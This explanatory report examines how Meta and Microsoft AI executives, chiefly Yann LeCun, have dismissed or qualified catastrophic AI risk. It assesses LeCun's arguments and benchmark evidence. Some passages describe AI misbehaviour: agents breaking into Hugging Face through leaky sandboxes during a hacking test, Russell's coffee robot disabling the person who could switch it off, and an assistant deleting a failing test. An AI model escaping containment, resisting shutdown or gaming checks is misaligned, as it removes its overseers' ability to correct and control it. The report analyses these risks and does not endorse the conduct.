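# How Meta's and Microsoft's AI leaders have played down catastrophic risk from AI

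## The executives, their roles and what counts as dismissing a risk

Since 2023 a growing number of AI researchers, including the heads of several companies that compete with Meta and Microsoft, have warned that AI could kill very large numbers of people or slip permanently out of human control. Leaders at Meta and Microsoft have mostly played these warnings down, though in different ways and to different degrees. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for seven years, has ridiculed the idea that AI poses such risks, and "dismissive" describes him well. It is a poor description of Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He rejects talk of doom but has also told radio listeners that they ought to be a little afraid.

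### Posts and dates

| Person | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Co-founder; chief executive from 2004 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | Founding director of its research laboratory from 2013, then chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 |
| Nick Clegg | Meta | Head of global affairs from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Alexandr Wang | Meta | Chief AI officer from June 2025 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Chief executive from 2014 |
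| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft | Chief executive of Microsoft AI from March 2024 |
| Brad Smith | Microsoft | President from 2015 |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft | Chief technology officer from 2017 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Chief scientific officer from 2020 |

Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, and Smith, a lawyer, put their companies' case to governments. Scott and Horvitz are technologists.

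LeCun's dates matter most because he has continued to talk about AI risk since leaving Meta. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 19 November 2025 that he was leaving to found a start-up, with Meta as a partner. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* reported that he would leave at the end of that year, after five years as founding director of FAIR, Meta's basic-research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist. His statements from 2026 on, as founder of AMI Labs, are therefore not those of a Meta executive. In the 2023 interview TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he acknowledged that working at Meta influenced his opinions to some extent.

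Wang joined Meta during LeCun's last months there. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and hired Wang, its 28-year-old chief executive, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. According to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*, the new division also had its own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create OpenAI's GPT-4.

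Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and then a start-up called Inflection AI, from which Microsoft hired him and several colleagues. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Those limits had ended by November 2025, when Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Microsoft's leaders had until then talked about the dangers of frontier AI mainly as backers and sellers of another company's models, but now they also talk as people who intend to build such systems themselves.

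### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. If a group without the necessary skill used a model to make a pathogen and a million people died, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If an AI system took over the world's infrastructure and defeated every attempt to remove it, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Loss of control is a broader term for any situation in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It can be local, as when a program copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operator tries to stop it.

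A language model is a system that learns to predict text and writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another. After "the capital of France is" it will almost always choose "Paris". A world model predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. For example, it might predict that a cup will fall if the system pushes it past the edge of a table. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that does most cognitive work about as well as people do, so that one system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its marketing. Speakers define AGI differently, which explains some of the disagreements in later sections. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans. Some people reserve the word for general ability, while others apply it to a single domain, such as chess, where programs reached that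 level decades ago. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a better one.

Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A coding assistant asked to make a failing test pass is misaligned if it deletes the test instead of fixing the code. Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the ability to limit what a system can do and to enforce those limits whatever its aims. A simple case is running the same assistant on a machine with no internet connection. His "humanist superintelligence" is very capable AI with limited autonomy that stays subordinate to people, such as a medical system that outperforms any doctor at diagnosis but cannot set its own goals.

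A company that releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters so anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Meta did with its Llama models. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its thresholds are the levels of capability or risk at which the policy requires safeguards, a delay or a halt. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook provides almost no uplift. In a coordinated slowdown, developers or governments agree to limit the pace of frontier development, for instance by capping the computing power for any one training run.

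### Four stances

People who play down the risk of AI catastrophe may be claiming that the danger is impossible or remote, that it is real but controllable, that it matters less than other problems, or that it is real but the proposed remedy is wrong. Commentary often conflates these claims. They need to be separated because evidence against one may not count against the others.

LeCun has made the boldest claim. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he answered "that's complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. This is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and more capable machines could prove it wrong. He made a milder claim to TIME, that current systems pose no existential risk. Someone can accept that claim and still worry about future systems.

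In the same TIME interview, LeCun made a different claim about future systems. "I think there's a way to make them safe," he said, by building limits into the objectives that a system pursues. This claim treats the danger as an engineering problem, so a failure of control would count against it, however intelligent the system. LeCun added that engineers had not begun to solve the problem because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so his confidence was a forecast about methods that did not exist. Suleyman also thinks that people can keep control, but only if they avoid building certain kinds of system. He told the BBC in December 2025, as reported by Shehadi in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, that a system which improves itself, sets its own goals and acts with complete autonomy looks like one that people could not control.

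The claim that other things matter more is a comparison of harms. LeCun made it after leaving Meta, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), where he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and pointed to their effect on teenagers' mental health. Axios reports that he sees the real danger as people making life-altering decisions based on exaggerated claims. His older remark to TIME, that AI's benefits to society were so large that one might want to live with the risks, is often wrongly cited as another example. He was talking about misuse of open models, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and he immediately conceded that for anyone who believes the risks are existential, there is no trade-off to make.

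An executive can also accept a risk but disagree about the remedy. Goldman and Kahn asked Suleyman about David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation. Suleyman said that Sacks was right about acceleration. He thought developers should go "as fast as possible within the constraints" of keeping the technology from doing harm, and the risks he had in mind included autonomous systems that act outside human intent. He therefore accepts the danger but does not see a general slowdown as the remedy. Zuckerberg's argument that markets and liability make a slowdown unnecessary is also mainly about the remedy.

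A person can consistently believe the danger is real, think engineers can manage it and oppose a pause, even while putting the odds of disaster at 10%. Denying the danger is harder to reconcile with the other positions, because if catastrophe is impossible, there is nothing to control. LeCun's two claims are consistent only if he means that dangerous systems are a long way off and that engineers will have learned to build them safely by the time they arrive. That is probably the fairest reading of him, though his language is much more absolute.

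"Dismissive" is a poor description of Suleyman, who said in the BBC interview that "fear is healthy and necessary." His containment thesis is consistent with his rejection of doom. He objects to fatalism, and he asks developers to prove they can contain a system before they go further with it.

### The statement of May 2023

The clearest early test of where these executives stood was the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at publication.

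Scott and Horvitz both signed the Center's statement under their Microsoft titles. Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection AI, ten months before he joined Microsoft. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also signed, though he no longer held a post there. The first fifty names on the Center's list include five people at OpenAI, five at Google DeepMind, two at Microsoft and none at Meta. Nadella, Smith, Zuckerberg and Clegg are not among them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, head the list, but LeCun did not sign.

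Signing a statement is better evidence of someone's views than not signing, since a busy chief executive may have many reasons to leave a petition alone. Scott and Horvitz signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war as a global priority, so no one can fairly say that they called that risk impossible or a distraction. But the statement gives no probability and recommends no policy, so its signatories could still believe that engineers would solve the problem and that a pause would be a mistake. The two senior Microsoft technologists could therefore sign it without contradicting themselves, even as the company went on selling AI products as fast as it could make them.

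### The few numbers

Researchers call their estimate of the probability of doom from AI p(doom). The figure is hard to interpret because people define "doom" differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The choice of definition can change the estimate severalfold. In one forecasting study cited in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, the same experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%. Many people who give a figure also leave out the period it covers.

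Leaders at other companies have given numbers anyway. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hinton gives a range of 10% to 20%, but says anyone who gives such a figure is guessing.

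Meta's and Microsoft's AI leaders have put almost no figures on catastrophic risk. LeCun comes closest. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, lists his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid". Other lists specify an asteroid that would wipe us out and convert the remark into a probability below 0.01%. The post or interview in which LeCun first made the comparison has not surfaced, so his original wording is unconfirmed, and the percentage may well be somebody else's conversion. It also doesn't match the comparison, because asteroids big enough to threaten the species strike perhaps once in a hundred million years, or about one chance in a million per century, whereas 0.01% is one in ten thousand.

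In September 2026, Axios quoted LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his earlier comparison with a giant asteroid, because few people think nuclear war is anywhere near as improbable as an asteroid strike of that kind. It is unclear whether his view has changed or he just chose a different comparison.

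As far as is known, Zuckerberg, Clegg, Wang, Nadella, Suleyman, Smith, Scott and Horvitz have not stated a probability of AI catastrophe. This matters most for the claim that other problems deserve more attention, which can't be judged without a probability, or at least a range. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. A reasonable person might rank the smaller figure below some present-day harms, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same with the larger one.

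## LeCun's argument that language models cannot become dangerously intelligent

LeCun's confidence that doom is improbable rests mainly on a technical judgement about language models. He thinks they lack abilities that any human-level intelligence needs, and that making them bigger will not supply those abilities. He set out the case at length in March 2024, in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and in the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). It runs roughly like this:

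1. People learn most of what they know about the world by seeing it and acting in it, and text records too little of that knowledge.
2. Language models have no persistent memory and no model of the physical world, and they can barely reason or plan.
3. They write one token at a time, and their errors compound as they go.
4. Scaling them up will therefore not produce human-level intelligence.
5. Systems so far below human level cannot threaten humanity, so fear of catastrophe is premature.

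Only the last step is about danger, and someone could accept the other four and still reject it.

LeCun expects machines to overtake people eventually in every domain, and he wrote on one of his Harvard slides that we should welcome it. But he thinks it is too early to worry about aligning such machines. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him comparing that worry today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, so the comparison works only if superhuman AI is also a couple of decades away, or at least needs a design that nobody has yet.

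LeCun usually compares AI systems to house cats. In interviews in 2023 and 2024 he called AI systems dumber than a cat, which follows from his argument. By his count a cat has only about 800 million neurons, but it can plan complex actions and anticipate how objects and its own body will move, and it learned none of this from language.

### What text leaves out

LeCun supports the first step with a calculation. A large language model of early 2024 was trained on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so the child's brain has received about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone, some fifty times the model's total.

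LeCun concludes that language is the easy part. In a May 2023 talk covered in Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, he said that "text is easy" compared with driving a car. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. Chess and integrals are easy for machines, while things any child can do are very hard for them. LeCun's standard examples are a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old who can clear a dinner table the first time they are asked.

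The calculation is weaker than it looks, because a byte count measures a channel's capacity and is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from it. What a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, while text is much denser. A short table of planetary orbits condenses centuries of observation into a few hundred bytes, and Fridman made a similar point in the interview when he called language "already very compressed". People born blind are also a problem for the argument, since they miss the whole visual stream and still reason as well as anyone. LeCun's answer is that touch has close to the bandwidth of vision, so a blind child also takes in far more data than a model does.

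Fridman also suggested that text conveys physics indirectly, since people joke about spilled drinks and a reader of enough jokes could work out that cups fall. LeCun replied that nobody writes down what everybody already knows, so most of what babies learn is absent from text. The record of his predictions below includes a test of this claim.

### Memory, reasoning and planning

LeCun's best evidence about reasoning is that a language model does the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is trivial, difficult or impossible to answer, because every token passes through the same fixed stack of layers. People spend longer on hard problems. LeCun likened the models to what psychologists call System 1, the fast, automatic thinking of an experienced driver on a familiar road, and said they had no System 2, the slow deliberation of a chess player in a difficult position.

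LeCun himself mentioned the way around this limit, which is that total computation grows with the number of tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a ten-token answer uses about a thousand times as much computation as one that answers at once. From late 2024, developers trained models to do this. LeCun had foreseen part of the change. He told Fridman that many systems would learn to plan their answers over the next few years, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. The reasoning models that followed, however, still write one token after another. LeCun considers this kind of search horribly inefficient compared with refining an answer internally before putting it into words. He may well be right, but developers have so far accepted the extra computation.

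Language models also have limited memory. A deployed model's parameters do not change as it works, and it can use only what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this among LeCun's objections in March 2026. Developers work around it by having the model write notes to files and read them back later. Such notes are a poor substitute for a memory that changes with experience, and LeCun can fairly say that the model itself still lacks one. But a model with these files can keep track of a long project, and anyone assessing risk has to assess the two together.

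### The 2022 architecture

LeCun proposed his alternative in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". A blog summary from that August, *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), lists the three problems he wanted to solve. The first was how machines could learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation. The second was how they could reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning, which adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error. The third was how they could learn to plan at several levels of detail and over several time scales. According to VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, the paper drew on neuroscience, cognitive science and earlier work by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

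The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s₀. An actor proposes a series of actions, a₁ to a_T. A world model f predicts the state that would follow each action, so that s_t = f(s_(t−1), a_t). A cost module scores the predicted states, a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The actor then revises its proposed actions to make the total cost as small as possible:

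cost = C_task(s_T) + C_guard(s₁) + … + C_guard(s_T)

C_task measures how far the final state is from the goal, and C_guard penalises unsafe states anywhere along the way. LeCun relies on these guardrail terms when he argues that people could control such a system. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories with this method, called model predictive control, since the 1960s. They mostly built their models of the rocket by hand, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn its own model of the world.

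LeCun illustrates planning at several levels with a trip from his New York University office to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane. The next level down aims to reduce the distance to the airport, so its plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels would plan smaller and smaller movements. A plain language model has no separate step in which it predicts the consequences of several possible actions and chooses among them.

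Learning the world model is the hard part. For about ten years, LeCun's group at Meta tried to train networks to predict video in full detail, and he described the result as "a complete failure". If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of a carpet it has not yet seen, and a network that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details like this. His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present into an abstract representation, another does the same for the future, and a predictor learns to infer the second representation from the first. The encoders can leave out unpredictable details such as the carpet's texture. But if they gave the same output for every input, the prediction would always be correct and the representations would be useless, so LeCun's group adds terms to the training objective that force the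 representations to carry information.

LeCun's plan is coherent and explains why he thinks training on more text is a mistake, but it is much less proven than the approach he rejects.

### The compounding-error formula

LeCun's best-known argument takes one line. Let e be the probability that any given token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent of one another and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability

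P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, or one error per thousand tokens, the probability of an error-free output is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. On his Harvard slides, LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had made the same argument in a 2023 philosophical debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. In posts from that year, reproduced in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he conceded that training can reduce e but said it cannot eliminate the problem.

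The algebra is sound, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the model, or some tool it uses, corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises from 0.005% to about 90%. The probability still falls exponentially, but it takes a hundred times as many tokens to fall as far. People also complete long tasks by correcting their mistakes. A programmer who makes a mistake every few minutes can still finish a large program because she runs tests, reads the error messages and fixes the bugs. LeCun's formula would apply equally well to her if mistakes could not be corrected.

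The other assumption is that errors are independent, which LeCun described to Fridman as "a very strong assumption". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) accepts the formula when errors are independent but calls it loose elsewhere, because a language model uses its earlier output as it writes. The paper cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text. It also points to the practice of sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one. If errors compounded uniformly, the samples would mostly be different failures, and voting would not help. Voting does help with reasoning, but it does little for facts the model never learned, because the model then makes the same mistake every time.

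Clustering also makes a long answer more likely to be free of errors. Suppose a model still averages one wrong token per thousand, but the wrong tokens come in runs of ten. A run then begins only once in about 10,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer has roughly a 90% chance of containing no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

Experiments on multiplication suggest that errors do affect one another. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model should easily get it right even after getting the other digits wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two models that often got the last digit wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. The paper calls compounding alone "not fully satisfying" as an explanation, because the earlier digits have no bearing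 on the last one. It suggests that a model may detect that its answer has gone wrong and then keep making errors. If so, the network already contains the information needed to catch the mistake, and a developer could train the model to use it.

Some recent research still supports LeCun's worry. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) observes that a model cannot take back an early error by itself, and that the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. The paper proposes training models to erase such errors, which challenges the assumption that they cannot recover. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also starts from the point that one wrong token corrupts everything the model conditions on afterwards. But it defines success more loosely than LeCun does, accepting any output whose distance from a reference answer is within some tolerance. For code,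 that distance can be the number of failed tests, so a program with an awkwardly named variable still passes.

LeCun also replies that training covers only a tiny part of what people might ask. He told Fridman that developers can fine-tune a model for perhaps 80% of questions, but that the rest are too varied to cover, and that a prompt unlike anything in training can make the model produce nonsense. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a long text may well drift away from the training examples, but argues that it won't necessarily become incoherent or false. Whether it does depends on how well the model generalises, which only experiments can settle.

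### Benchmark results to September 2026

Data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, bear directly on the formula. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

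These values are somewhat uncertain. A correction in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear criteria for success, which suits language models better than an office job with vague instructions would.

LeCun's formula fits this progress well. If a model makes unrecovered errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by that rate. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years therefore means that the rate fell roughly 270-fold. Errors do compound, but this has not stopped models from completing longer tasks, because developers have kept reducing the error rate. Part of his complaint still stands, since by the same arithmetic a model that finishes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks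 of about 14 minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of LeCun's point about cats and children. It places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

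Only the 62.7% is comparable with other models' scores. The gap between the two figures also gives LeCun's argument some support, since it suggests that much of the system's memory is outside the model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and playing simple games is very different from working in a kitchen. Even so, a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems can only retrieve text they were trained on.

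FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that the best score had risen from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by Astra. It also reported that Epoch considered the tier saturated after Astra solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, and Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it.

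### How his predictions have fared

| Made in | Prediction or description | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
| 2023 | Autoregressive language models will have a shelf life of about five years | Not due until 2028; they still lead the field |
| 2024 | Language models are not good for reasoning, planning or mathematics | Out of date for mathematics and much reasoning |
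| 2024 | They are not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators | Out of date |
| 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will have a very different blueprint | Wrong so far |
| 2024 | They cannot be made factual | Still true if it means free of errors |
| 2023 to 2026 | Scaling them will not reach human-level intelligence | Unsettled |

LeCun gave the table example in an interview in January 2022. He said that no text explains what happens to the object, so even a far more powerful successor to the GPT models of the day would never learn it. Chatbots were answering the question correctly by early 2023. One example proves little about physical understanding in general, but LeCun chose this one because he thought language models would not get it right.

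*Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes on the same May 2023 talk, contains the forecast of a short shelf life. Some of the entries for 2024 describe weaknesses in the models of the time, so it would be unfair to call them failed predictions. But LeCun had cited those weaknesses as signs of a flaw that no amount of training could remove, and training has since removed several of the weaknesses.

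LeCun's claims have held up worst when he said language models could not do a specific intellectual task. His claims about reliability have held up better. The benchmarks above don't test his claims about physical skill, since a system can score 97.6% on FrontierMath without being able to wash dishes.

### His replies, and the company he founded

LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said of reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models that "this is just not going to happen." PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that he repeated this view in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models appeared. He also defended it in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who sees more potential in the current architecture, according to The Decoder.

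LeCun has conceded that language models are becoming more useful. In March 2026, he told Wired that they were "becoming really good at generating code" and would probably become useful in many more areas, but would not lead to human-level intelligence, The News International reported. In June he went a little further, telling the VivaTech conference that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). A slow path would still reach the goal eventually, unlike the "off-ramp" he described to TIME in 2023. But one remark on stage is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, and three weeks later he was again explaining why he thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

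By then he had left Meta to build the alternative. According to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), he told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had supported his research on world models. But he said the people Meta hired for its superintelligence push cared only about language models, and that staying had become politically difficult. His company, AMI Labs, began as a project inside Meta's research laboratory, according to Observer. In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former engineering head at the Meta laboratory, is chief executive. They want to sell systems for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care.

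LeCun's own company now gives him a financial interest in the failure of language models, although he held the same opinion for years while he worked for a company that was spending billions on them. He told the VivaTech audience that his company's approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. If he is right that world models are the missing piece, his company is trying to remove the obstacle that makes fear premature, and the limits of language models are reassuring only until it or someone else builds something better.

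### "Not human-level" and "not dangerous"

LeCun attributes much of his disagreement with Hinton to their different views of how capable language models are. He told TIME that Hinton rates the models' intelligence more highly than LeCun does and is more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI, which is why Hinton began to worry. By that reasoning, the results of 2026 should move LeCun somewhat closer to Hinton's view.

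Even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human level, his conclusion that they are harmless also assumes that only a generally intelligent system can do catastrophic damage. Nothing in his argument supports that assumption. To help someone make a pathogen, a model needs detailed information about biology, but it doesn't need the ability to load a dishwasher. LeCun accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow domains, and Meta's own safety framework sets thresholds for particular kinds of harm without requiring a model to be generally intelligent.

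When TIME asked LeCun about misuse in 2023, he compared the scenarios to James Bond villains and pointed out that open models had been available for years without massive abuse. That was fair evidence about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about models that can work on a software task for a day.

Unreliability is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, whereas a customer who buys an accounting system needs it to be right nearly every time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This reasoning holds fairly well for searching software for vulnerabilities, but not for every kind of attack, since a failed attempt may destroy scarce materials or alert the target.

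In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported that August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but the agents carried it out by writing code, the skill LeCun had singled out for praise in March, and they could do so whether or not they were as intelligent as a cat.

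LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. He may be right about the sandboxes, but his claim is about engineering and oversight, and it implies that the agents were capable enough to need containing. It is also hard to reconcile with his Harvard slides, where he wrote that language models "are not controllable". The Effective Altruism Forum post described this tension early on, noting that LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that these models cannot be controlled, but is unworried because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. As the models get stronger, he has to rely more on good engineering and on his separate claim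 that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate.

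## LeCun's argument that intelligent machines would not seek control

LeCun's other main argument applies even if machines become much smarter than people. He says the wish to dominate comes from evolution and is not a necessary part of intelligence, and that machines will have only the objectives people build into them. He argues that those objectives can include guardrails a machine cannot override, and that engineers will make such machines safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. Critics have raised a serious objection to each of these premises, and LeCun has answered some of the objections better than others.

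### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case for general readers in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Animals' goals came from natural selection, which favoured those that tried to survive and reproduce. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals rise in the group, so people tend to associate it with power. AI systems did not evolve this way, they argue, and so had no need to develop a survival instinct.

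The essay cites other intelligent animals as evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over females, so the essay concludes that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun made a similar point in a 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, saying that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead.

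These examples show that an intelligent creature need not want to dominate its own kind, but they don't show that it is harmless to others. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, pointed out in the same series of interviews that people have usually driven other species extinct while pursuing something else, as when they cleared rainforest to make money. The cleverest person in a group seldom rules it, but the cleverest species has more power than the others, and it gained that power without seeking status among them.

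The essay also concedes that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and it describes a hypothetical third world war fought by superintelligent robots under human command. Its argument, even if sound, therefore rules out only an accidental takeover, not catastrophes that people cause with AI.

### The coffee robot

The main objection is that a machine could seek power without an instinct for it. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and can keep others from interfering, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek these same things. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the thread.

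Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is then:

leave the person alone: 1 − p

press the button: 1

Pressing the button is better however small p is. The goal of delivering coffee is enough to lead the robot to this result, without any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

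LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it such an objective. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, so manufacturers fit brakes. He is right within Russell's model. If the designer subtracts a penalty k for pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − k, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever k is larger than p, the chance of a switch-off. If that chance is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

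But that penalty covers only the button, and the robot could lock the kitchen door instead. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that people were trying to avoid that too. A designer who had penalised only killing would have missed the force field. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

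Zador's better point was that attacking people is risky. Let r be the chance that others retaliate and stop the robot after it presses the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − r, so the robot gains by pressing only if r is smaller than p. For a weak robot r is close to 1, so violence would probably fail to get the coffee. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638, a solution that is correct but not natural. He was right that Russell's model shows only that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to disable people, not how often that reason would prevail. But r falls as machines become more capable, so the risk of retaliation restrains a superintelligent machine least.

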